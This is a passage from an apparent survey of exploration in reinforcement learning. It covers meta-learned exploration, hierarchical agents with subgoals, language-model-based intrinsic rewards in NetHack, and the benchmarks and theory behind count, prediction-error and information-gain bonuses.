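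Reward is an indirect measure of exploration, so these results are only indirect evidence for their claim that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. If every episode brings a new task, no agent can benefit from what it has learned, however much it explores. Thompson sampling has exploration built in, and its score also falls to about zero. The maps of where the agent went in Frozen Lake are better evidence. At first it visited many cells, including holes, and later it kept to a few routes and mostly avoided the holes. In some runs, though, the agent never found the goal, found it by luck and stopped exploring, or wasted time walking into walls.

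The third condition mattered less than the researchers expected. When they removed all credit for later episodes, the bandit agent did about as well as before. In Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but the agent still did much better than chance. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary almost randomly with the details of its record, so uncertain actions sometimes look best, much as in Thompson sampling. They present this as a hypothesis, without a theoretical proof.

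In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) found tasks in which all three conditions hold but exploration still does not emerge. In one bandit problem with 100 pulls, the first arm always gives 0.5. The other arms give 0 on average, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. An untrained agent can't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, so it gets less reward by trying other arms than by pulling the first. Training therefore discourages experimenting, and the agent never learns to use the results.

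Four of five RL² runs ended up pulling only the first arm, for a total reward of 50. The average over all five was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. RL² did well when the first arm gave 0 instead of 0.5, so it had failed to explore because exploring meant giving up the first arm's reward. Similarly, in a dark gridworld where most of the hidden objects were harmful, RL² and another method learned to move very little, but they explored normally when no object was harmful.

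Rentschler and Roberts's agent may have avoided this trap because it learned from records of random actions. Those records contained plenty of exploration, regardless of what the agent had learned to prefer.

Norman and Clune address this problem by training two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploring policy gets credit when the exploiting policy earns more in its next episode than before, regardless of what the exploring policy itself earns. This approach earned 127.7 in the bandit problem. The credit is much like an intrinsic reward, although it comes entirely from later extrinsic reward. It also resembles the lifetime objective in Random ABC, under which a visit to A that brings negative reward could still count as a success.

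Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to language models that act in several steps, in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They gave a model up to three attempts at each task and credited each action with the return from later attempts as well as the current one. Its success rate was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. The model also kept more of the behavioural variety that ordinary training tends to remove. It wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and used it in the next, so the changed objective may account for only part of the gain.

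However, the objective does seem to matter. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language agents trained only on task reward mostly gained little from an exploration stage before the task, and sometimes did worse with one. Agents that were also rewarded for exploring used the stage well. This fits Rentschler and Roberts's third condition if the task-only training gave no credit for what agents learned before the task.

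Learned exploration, like learned rewards, depends on the range of training tasks. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a variant of RL² in a gridworld where both the arrangement of the cells and their rewards could change. Training on more arrangements or more reward functions improved performance on new tasks, but the agent came close to its training performance only with a wide variety of both. Their own method adds a hand-designed bonus for reaching states that are new within a series of attempts, and a user can increase or decrease the bonus when the agent meets a new task.

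## Experiments with agents that set themselves explicit subgoals

Zheng and colleagues had to infer any subgoals in their gridworld rewards from plots or learning curves. In other agents, one part chooses a subgoal and another earns an intrinsic reward for reaching it, which should make the subgoals easier to inspect. Each of these experiments raises three questions: can anyone see what the subgoals are, do they hold across a family of problems, and did the researchers measure how hard they are to reach?

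### Managers, workers and options

Researchers often call the part of an agent that chooses subgoals the manager and the part that pursues them the worker. In the room with the locked door, the manager might choose the subgoal "hold the key". The worker would choose the individual moves and earn an intrinsic reward for picking up the key. The manager would learn from the extrinsic reward for opening the door. Because the manager makes far fewer decisions than the worker, it is easier to work out which of its decisions led to the reward.

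In a closely related design, the manager chooses among options, which are reusable skills. An option consists of a rule for where it can start, a policy, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their overview of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that many methods also give each option its own reward. The reward and the termination function together describe a subgoal.

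An early deep-learning example comes from Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their manager turns each screen of a video game into a list of numbers, s, and chooses a direction g in which those numbers should change. The worker's intrinsic reward at step t is

(1/10) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to 10.

The cosine is 1 if the change since step t − i was exactly in the direction chosen at that step, and −1 if it was in exactly the opposite direction. The worker also receives the extrinsic reward.

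In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers interpreted each chosen direction by finding the later state that best matched it. A few places in the first room came up repeatedly, including a ladder and the key. Other researchers had earlier hand-picked roughly the same two places as subgoals. The agent solved the room in fewer than 200 million steps, while an ordinary recurrent agent needed more than 300 million. The manager discounted distant rewards less than the recurrent agent did, which may explain part of the difference.

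These subgoals are visible only in one room that never changes. The transfer experiment changed how often the agent acted but kept the games the same. Vezhnevets and colleagues fixed the manager's horizon at ten steps and did not measure how hard its subgoals were to reach.

### Option rewards learned across many tasks

*Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, MODAC, that learns its subgoal rewards. MODAC has one neural network for the manager and one each for the options' policies, rewards and termination functions. The manager can choose an option or a single action. It receives a description of the current task, but the options do not, which encourages the agent to learn options that are useful in many tasks.

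Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the manager learns from the task reward, and each option's policy learns from that option's reward. In the outer loop, the updated agent acts in new episodes, often on a different task, and a meta-gradient adjusts the option rewards and termination functions to increase the task reward the agent earns. For example, if a small change to one option's reward makes its policy head for the upper-left room more often, and the agent then does better on the next task, the outer loop changes that option's reward further in the same direction.

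An agent could ignore the options and use only single actions, or change options at every step. To discourage this, Veeriah and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the manager's reward whenever an option ended. The penalty applied only during training. In the tests, they froze the options' policies and termination functions and gave them to an untrained manager.

The simpler experiment used a grid of four connected rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal. The training goals were concentrated in three of the rooms, and the test goals were in cells never used as training goals. With four options, three each led from anywhere in the grid to one of the rooms with training goals. The fourth was redundant and led to either of two of those rooms. With eight options, five had clear destinations, two only moved the agent left, and one had no obvious purpose. The researchers set the number of options,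 so training did not determine how many subgoals the domain has.

The harder experiment used DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes that the agent sees in first person. It had four kinds of task, such as finding a marked location or collecting objects, and every episode used a newly generated maze. The agent discovered five options for each kind of task in small mazes, and a new manager then used those options in larger mazes.

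| | Four rooms | DeepMind Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an option | 5.5 steps | 12 steps |
| Share of the new manager's choices that were options | 56% | 64% |
| Share of all steps spent in options | over 85% | over 95% |
| New manager compared with an agent without options | learned faster | learned faster on all four kinds of task, and finished higher on three |

Veeriah and colleagues showed the faster learning as curves and did not calculate a speed-up. New managers also learned faster with MODAC's options than with those from two earlier methods, in which every option learns from the task reward. The main curves leave out the 200 million frames used to discover the DeepMind Lab options. On one kind of task, however, the researchers used only 5 or 10 million frames to discover the options and counted those frames as part of MODAC's training. MODAC still learned faster than the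 agent without options.

In the four rooms the subgoals are easy to see, because arrows on the grid show where each option goes. In the mazes the researchers could only draw sample paths. Different options explored in different ways, and the manager often switched to single actions once it was close to the goal. Some of these options may search the maze rather than head for a subgoal. The researchers did not plot the option rewards in either experiment, so the options' destinations are inferred from the learned policies.

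Larger, unfamiliar mazes test generality more strongly than the gridworld experiments of Zheng and colleagues did. But they test the skills that the rewards produced, not whether the rewards could train new skills.

An option's length is a poor measure of how hard its destination is to reach, especially since the switching cost favours long options. Width would not distinguish good subgoals from bad ones in the four rooms either, because every cell has width 1, as in the 1,000-cell corridor. The options must help the manager in some other way, most likely by taking it quickly to parts of the grid where goals tend to be.

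### Separating better subgoals from better exploration

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, had already tested where such benefits come from. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with or without a maze. Agents with managers did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

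HIRO was the best of the agents with managers. Every ten steps, its manager chose a position for the robot to move to, and the worker's intrinsic reward was higher the closer the robot came to that position. This might help because positions are easier to learn about than the forces on eight or so joints, or because heading for positions takes the robot to more interesting places.

To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent alongside HIRO. This "shadow" agent had no manager or subgoals, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience. If subgoals mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should still have struggled. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as its updates added up rewards over several steps. An ordinary agent with the same kind of updates but none of HIRO's data failed.

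Further experiments tested whether agents could collect the good data without a manager. One method alternated between an agent that learned the task and another that learned to reach randomly chosen positions. The other alternated among five agents that all learned the task, with no subgoals. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Both usually worked better when one agent stayed in control for several steps before the next took over.

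Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration. If random subgoals do nearly as well as chosen ones, a high success rate is weak evidence that an agent chose well. Random subgoals would be a useful control in any such experiment, but *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* does not include them. Its comparison with two other option methods helps somewhat, because those agents also commit to a behaviour for several steps and still learned more slowly.

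The result doesn't refute the planning account, however. Each agent learned a single task with one robot, and the researchers mention transfer between tasks as a possible benefit they did not test. Bonet and Geffner's claim is about subgoals that work across a whole domain. Random positions might be enough to get one robot through one corridor but useless for finding a key in a larger building. A good subgoal should also improve exploration, so finding better exploration does not rule out that the subgoals were good.

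### Rewards from a language model's preferences

The agents described so far all had to discover useful subgoals by acting. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) point out that a person who wants to open a locked door knows that a key is useful before trying one. Language models have learned much of this common sense from text, and Motif turns it into an intrinsic reward.

The test environment was NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters and collects items. A short message describes an event on 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers collected messages from agents that had trained on the game score and grouped them into 500,000 pairs. They asked Llama 2, a language model, which message in each pair was the better sign of progress, and let it answer "neither".

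A small neural network r then learned to give higher numbers to the preferred messages. It assumes that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If r is 2 for "The door opens." and 0 for "It's solid stone.", the formula gives an 88% probability of preferring the first. Training adjusts the values of r until these probabilities fit the language model's answers. The agent never consults the language model while playing.

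Two changes make r usable as a reward. Messages that score below the median give no reward, and the reward for a message is divided by N³ when it appears for the Nth time in an episode, so even endless repetition gives a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. This division works much like the memory in the Delivery reward. Without it, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to interact with objects that its action set did not let it use.

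The subgoals are easy to read because the researchers ranked the messages by reward. Opening a door, moving a boulder, going down stairs, finding a hidden passage and killing small monsters rank near the top, while kicking a kitten ranks near the bottom. Opening a door earns no points but often leads to something useful, so its reward predicts later progress, as a good shaping potential does. The list also has some errors, such as a high reward for "It's a wall.", and the language model tended to prefer longer messages.

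Some of this knowledge came from the researchers, whose standard prompt listed killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs as ways to raise the score. Agents still did well without these hints, but not as well as with them.

The reward resembles the list of useful events that Metoyer's search found. It depends only on the message and how often it has appeared, so opening a door earns the same reward whether or not the agent needs to go through it. A sketch rule would add a condition for giving the reward. The events are general in that they apply to every dungeon the game can generate, but the researchers tested this only within NetHack. They didn't measure how hard it is to get from one rewarded event to the next.

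Klissarov and colleagues measured the game score and success on tasks that reward only reaching a certain place. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. Agents with Motif also made progress towards the third and fourth levels of the dungeon, while agents with only the task reward, or with that reward and a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded there. In the hardest task, finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, agents with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time.

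But those agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a monster whose body causes hallucinations, eat it, and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. The researchers discovered this by watching the agents play. When they changed the task so that hallucinated oracles did not count, agents still succeeded, though less often. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also led agents to go down the dungeon as intended.

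This is an extreme case of the problem Nachum and colleagues raised. The rewarded events did help, probably by teaching the agent to survive and fight, but the success rate was misleading about what they had helped it to do.

### Learning from the agent's own messages

Motif needs a collection of messages before training starts, and its collection came from agents that had already trained on the game score. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that doesn't need messages collected in advance. (This Zheng is not the one who ran the gridworld experiments.) A language model labels the agent's messages while the agent is learning, and the reward function changes as the labels arrive.

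The experiments compared three ways of using the labels. The simplest looks up each message in a table and gives a reward if the language model has labelled it helpful. The second trains a network to predict those labels, so it can also judge new messages. The third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does. The network that predicted simple labels matched Motif on three of four tasks and came close on the oracle task. The lookup table was often nearly as good, and ranking pairs brought no clear gain. Early in NetHack, then, it seems to matter which events earn a reward, but not much how large each reward is.

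Another comparison agent used no language model. It was rewarded for messages whose words resembled a written goal, and the reward shrank when a message was repeated. It did almost as well as ONI on these tasks, but failed completely when the reward did not shrink. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from rewarding roughly relevant events when they were new. The simpler method failed when the goal was more specific. Its agents behaved almost identically whether the goal was "collect gold but do not kill monsters" or the reverse, while ONI's agents followed the instructions.

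### Named skills that work together

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of preferences to build a manager and its workers. It described five skills in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to identify cursed items. A language model's preferences supplied a separate reward for each skill. A larger language model wrote the code that determined when each skill could start and stop.

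The manager is also a program. When a user describes a task, the language model writes code that chooses among the skills, and the agent carries out the task with no further training. The table gives success rates for reaching three places in the dungeon. The agents in the last two columns trained separately for each task.

| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
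| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi (the oracle's level) | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed between 7% and 25% of attempts at three longer tasks, such as reaching a certain experience level, then selling an item and surviving for another 300 steps. The other methods tested never completed any of them.

The experiment shows that the same few skill rewards can serve many tasks. It doesn't show that a program can discover the skills, which are visible here because people named them. The manager's program also includes conditions, which Motif's list of events lacks. An instruction to start trading when a shopkeeper is in view has the same form as a sketch rule, but nothing guarantees that the program will avoid cycles or that each skill can reach its goal.

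One experiment comes close to measuring how hard the skills are to learn. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most of the skills earned little of their own reward. When the agent switched between skills within an episode, it learned the basic ones early and used them to reach shops and altars, where it could learn the others. Trading, for example, is hard to learn from the start of the game but easier once another skill has brought the agent to a shop. Sketch width likewise measures how hard each subgoal is to reach from the previous one.

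### Estimating how hard a subgoal is to reach

In the 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues write that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure" in this field. They compare methods by how much they help with exploration, identifying which decisions led to a reward, transfer, and making agents understandable. They also warn that finding a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one, so it may be worthwhile only if the agent reuses its skills. A badly chosen hierarchy can also slow learning.

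One family of methods in the overview, skill chaining, does estimate how hard subgoals are to reach. It works backwards from the final goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal and a function I(s) that estimates the probability that the option will succeed from state s. The states where this probability is high become the subgoal of the next option, and the agent repeats the process until the chain reaches the start. In the locked room, an option for opening the door might succeed 90% of the time when the robot stands beside the door with the key, so that situation would become the next subgoal.

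The agent learns I(s) from its own attempts. After each step from s to s′, it moves I(s) towards 1 if s′ achieves the subgoal, and towards I(s′) otherwise. A low estimate can mean the subgoal is hard to reach, the policy is still poor, or the agent has little data about that state, so some versions also track how uncertain the estimate is. The agent needs another way to reach the final goal for the first time, such as a demonstration or an exploration bonus.

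I(s) measures difficulty for a particular agent at a particular stage of training, so it may be more relevant to a learning agent than width is, but it is harder to generalize. Picking up the package in the Delivery domain has width 1 on a grid of any size. An option that picks it up 90% of the time on a 5 by 5 grid may fail on a 50 by 50 grid, and the agent would have to try the option there to find out.

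## Tests and exact analyses of exploration bonuses

Researchers often compare learned rewards with exploration bonuses. The same bonus formula applies to any task, and nobody has to learn or write down a subgoal first. The meaning of such a comparison depends on how well the bonuses work.

### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest bonus for entering a state s is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the agent earns 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The error in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about what happens in that state.

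Counting fails when the state is a screen image, because hardly any image appears twice and N stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their agent trains a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be that probability before the model learns from the current screen, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model simply recorded frequencies over n screens, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

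N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, N̂ is about 1.9 and the bonus 1/√N̂ is 0.72. If it rises only to 0.0201, the model has learned very little from the screen, so N̂ is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07.

Two newer bonuses use prediction errors. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for both. The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, turns each state into a short list of features φ(s) and predicts the features of the next state s′ from the current features and the action. The bonus is the squared error, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖². If the predicted features are (0.2, 0.9) and the actual features are (1, 1), the bonus is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. A second network predicts the action from the features before and after it, which favours features that the agent's actions influence.

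Random network distillation (RND) computes an exploration bonus from two networks, without predicting the future. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and the other, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², which is small for screens that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones.

### Attraction to noise

Suppose the robot is rewarded for prediction error, and a display in its room shows a random 0 or 1 at every step. The best prediction for the display is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. The robot learns to predict everything else in the room exactly, so those errors fall to zero. Eventually it earns its bonus only by watching the display.

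Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction error contains both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with experience, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which experience cannot remove.

The other bonuses have some protection. The counts for both digits keep rising, so the count bonus shrinks toward zero. RND's target depends only on the current screen, so f̂ can learn it for both digits. But if the display showed random six-digit numbers, there would be a million states, and either bonus could last a very long time. ICM's features may leave out a display that the robot can't affect, since it doesn't help to identify the robot's actions, but they are more likely to include a display that changes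 when the robot presses a button.

### Novelty for a learner and for a planner

A count bonus depends on how often the agent has seen a whole state. The planning search IW(k) instead keeps a state if it contains any new combination of up to k facts. The difference is large when there are many objects. In the Delivery problem with five packages on a 10 by 10 grid, a count bonus gives the full reward for the first visit to each of about a trillion states, while IW(1) keeps at most 606 of them.

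Count bonuses have guarantees. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2008 method whose bonus of β/√N limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy after a finite time. But such guarantees depend on the number of whole states, which usually grows exponentially with the number of objects. The bound on IW(k) depends on the number of facts instead, and the search is sure to find the goal if the problem's width is at most k. A planner can therefore use a measure of novelty that ignores the goal, because it can try everything that counts as new and check whether any of it is the goal.

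Pseudo-counts can fall between the two measures, depending on the probability model. Suppose the agent has made 100 observations in the corridor where a robot fetches a package. The robot was in cell 2 in half of them and holding the package in the other half, so the exact count for "in cell 2 and holding the package" is 0. A model that treats the two facts as independent gives this state a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would rise to (51/101)² ≈ 0.255 after one observation of the state. The pseudo-count is therefore about 37.

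Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which would be 0.5 for the exact count and 0.008 for this pseudo-count. The independent model treats as familiar the same state that IW(1) discards, and every successful delivery passes through that state. The theory of width identifies the problems in which IW(1) can discard such states without harm, but nobody appears to have worked out a similar theory for pseudo-counts. Bellemare and colleagues' model predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours, so it can register some combinations but not others.

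### Early success on Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers first judged these bonuses largely by learning speed and score. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared a prediction-error bonus with three other ways of exploring on 14 Atari games. The bonus gave the largest area under the learning curve in seven of them.

The best-known success came a year later on Montezuma's Revenge. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent with a pseudo-count bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million.

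The map of visited rooms is better evidence of exploration than the score, but the results also depended on other parts of the agent. Both agents learned partly from the full return of each episode, not only from their own estimates of future reward. Without the full returns, the agent with the bonus still explored more, but its performance soon deteriorated.

The bonus was also less effective with another learning algorithm, A3C. After 200 million frames on Montezuma's Revenge, A3C with the bonus averaged 1,127 points, but only 143 when the researchers ended a training episode each time the player lost a life. Across 60 games, A3C failed to learn on 15 without the bonus and 10 with it. But plain A3C had the best score of three agents on 26 games, and A3C with the bonus had the best score on 24.

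### The same learner for every bonus

By 2019, researchers had reported much higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge with newer bonuses, but they had also changed the learning algorithms and the amount of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues held these fixed. They added each bonus to Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, and trained each version for 200 million frames per game. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them on other games.

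Two controls, ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, used no bonus. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. NoisyNets adds noise to the network's weights, so the agent's choices vary. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games and gave the final scores. The first seven games in the table are those that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, and the last four are easy to explore.

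| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-count | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,332 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
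| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 5,433 | 6,499 | 6,416 | 6,016 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

The bonuses helped a great deal on Montezuma's Revenge, but RND did barely better than the older pseudo-count. On the other hard games, no bonus clearly improved on ε-greedy exploration, and on Gravitar they all did worse. The pseudo-count also lowered the score on three of the four easy games. Differences on single games can be unreliable because each curve averages only five runs, but the pattern held across the full set of 60 games, with the bonuses helping on a few and hurting by about as much on others.

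Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested whether the bonuses did poorly because they had been tuned on Montezuma's Revenge or trained too briefly. Tuning the pseudo-count and RND on five easier games instead raised scores on some of those games but helped little elsewhere. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games, except that RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays important steps more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without returning to it many times. However, they tested RND's bonus without other techniques that its inventors had found important, so their results are about the bonuses themselves and don't rule out that a complete system built around one could do better.

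### Later benchmarks and language models

A bonus can also fail because of implementation details unrelated to novelty. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reimplemented eight bonuses and compared their results with published ones. On DoorKey-8x8, a small key-and-door task from Minigrid, RND reached an 82% success rate after a million steps, compared with 0% in earlier work. On the larger DoorKey-16x16, the success rate after ten million steps was 60% for both RND and ICM, up from 0% in earlier work, while RIDE's was 12%, down from 25%.

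Scaling strongly affected how well the bonuses worked. In Super Mario Bros., RND earned nothing unless its inputs were scaled using a running mean and standard deviation. Almost every bonus also needed similar scaling of the reward. A learned reward that beats a bonus may therefore have beaten only a poor implementation of it, especially in tasks as sensitive as these.

The benefit also depended on how hard the goal was to find. In one fixed maze, an agent with only the task reward never found the goal. Bonuses helped there, particularly when the agent estimated future task reward and future bonus separately. When each episode used one of 200 mazes, some of them easy, the agent without a bonus reached the goal half the time, and bonuses did not significantly improve on that.

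A bonus given as a reward is also limited because the agent receives it only after entering the new state. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds a bonus to the agent's estimate of an action's value, so the agent can rate an action highly before trying it. A planner needs this kind of bonus less because its description of the actions already specifies which states come next.

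Researchers have recently applied count-based bonuses to language models that learn to reason. Each token, a word or part of a word, is a step, so a single answer can earn hundreds of bonuses. *Count Counts* (2025) argues that adding them up exaggerates the uncertainty. If each of 100 independent steps has a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10, but the individual standard deviations add up to 100. The method also keeps a bonus only where several adjacent tokens have high values, and limits its weight so that the reward for a correct answer still dominates. According to the paper, the model may explore aimlessly without such limits.

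### What the best policy for a bonus learns

Benchmark results depend on the learner and its settings as well as the bonus. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) studied bonuses without a learner. They worked out which policy earns the most intrinsic reward and examined how much that policy can find out about its environment.

The main example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, after a delay the agent doesn't know, or never. On the first step, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, which are partly random but produced by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

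Inspection is more informative than playing. An agent that inspected could generate a realistic record of playing, because it knows the display's rule and has its own record of the alarm. An agent that played can't reliably infer the answer to the inspection, because however long the alarm stays silent, it may still ring later or never ring.

The general definition follows the same idea. Policy A is at least as informative as policy B if a long enough record from A can be turned into an imitation of any finite record from B, as accurately as one likes. The rule for doing this may use chance, but it has to work in every possible world without access to which world is real. If B's records can't imitate A's in the same way, A is strictly more informative. For records of fixed lengths, the error is

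δ(A, B) = inf over rules G of sup over worlds Q of d(G(A_Q), B_Q),

where A_Q and B_Q are the distributions of the records in world Q, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error in imitating an inspection is (1 − s)/2. A policy that always plays has an error of 1/2, no better than tossing a coin for the answer.

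The table shows which choice earns the most reward under different objectives:

| Objective | How the rewards add up | Best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | any fixed run of at least 64 steps | never inspect |
| Surprise at each observation | discounted | never inspect |
| Empowerment (influence over later observations) | discounted, or average per step | never inspect |
| Information gain | fixed run, or discounted | always inspect |
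| Information gain | total over an endless run | inspecting and playing tie |

The count bonus favours playing because it rewards variety. An agent that sees the same observation 64 times earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√64, or about 14.6. One that sees two different observations 32 times each earns about 19.9, even if it learns nothing from either. The surprise objective has the noise problem again, because the display's random colours remain surprising even though the agent knows the rule. Empowerment favours playing because the agent can't influence anything on a blank display.

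Information gain measures how much the agent's uncertainty about the world falls, so the display adds no reward. But over an endless run without discounting, the total averages 2 bits for every policy, because even a player who waits forever learns whether the alarm rings. The objective then doesn't reflect that this player can't have the answer by any fixed time.

Rewarding changes in belief can lead an agent to prefer the choice that teaches it less. In another example, one choice reveals four hidden bits at once, and the other reveals three of them one by one but never the fourth. There are 16 equally likely worlds. If the reward is the sum of absolute changes in their probabilities, the first choice earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. The second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers it. Information gain ranks the choices correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for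 the second.

Viteri and colleagues also proved that such a reward is sure to succeed under certain conditions. There must be finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent must start by giving every world a nonzero probability. If the reward is total undiscounted information gain, a strictly more informative policy then always earns more. If some policy can learn everything that acting in the environment could reveal, the policies that earn the most are exactly those that do so. The same holds for the Brier reward, which is the sum of squared changes in belief. The theorem does not cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays.

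These results are about policies that maximize the objective exactly. An agent in training may try inspection by accident and learn from it, even if its final policy never inspects. These results also don't conflict with Bellemare and colleagues' argument that a bonus equal to the information gained at each step shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal learning. That argument is about an agent still learning the task, while Viteri and colleagues' theorem ranks finished policies by the total information they gather.

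Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement in information, even with infinitely many worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tested simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds. One version led to policies with lower error than the Brier reward did in 18 sets, equal error in two and higher error in two. An earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the Brier reward, so the practical advantage of such scores remains uncertain.

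### Bonuses that fade

An exploration bonus usually isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. A simple precaution is to reduce its weight on a fixed schedule, but the weight then falls whether or not the agent has learned anything. Caron and colleagues instead studied bonuses that disappear as the agent's uncertainty does. If θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, the information gain from a new observation is

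IG = H(θ before) − H(θ after),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. Looking at it gives 1 bit, and looking again gives 0. A random display whose rule the agent knows gives 0 from the start.

They proved that bonuses of this kind converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the world's dynamics and rewards, after which it learns from the task reward alone. Exact beliefs take too much computation in most tasks, so their method approximates them, for example with a group of neural networks. It also uses the learned model to plan towards informative states several steps away. The method substantially outperformed the others they tested on sparse-reward and purely exploratory tasks. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) describes a curiosity bonus for groups of agents that is also meant to fade when exploration no longer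 matters.

An exploration bonus that fades is not always desirable. The simulated bird in Singh and colleagues' experiment needed its bonus throughout its life, because the worm kept moving and the bird couldn't remember where it had looked. A bonus that fades as uncertainty falls would suit an agent that can represent what it doesn't know, in a world that stays the same long enough to learn.

### Novelty and progress towards a goal

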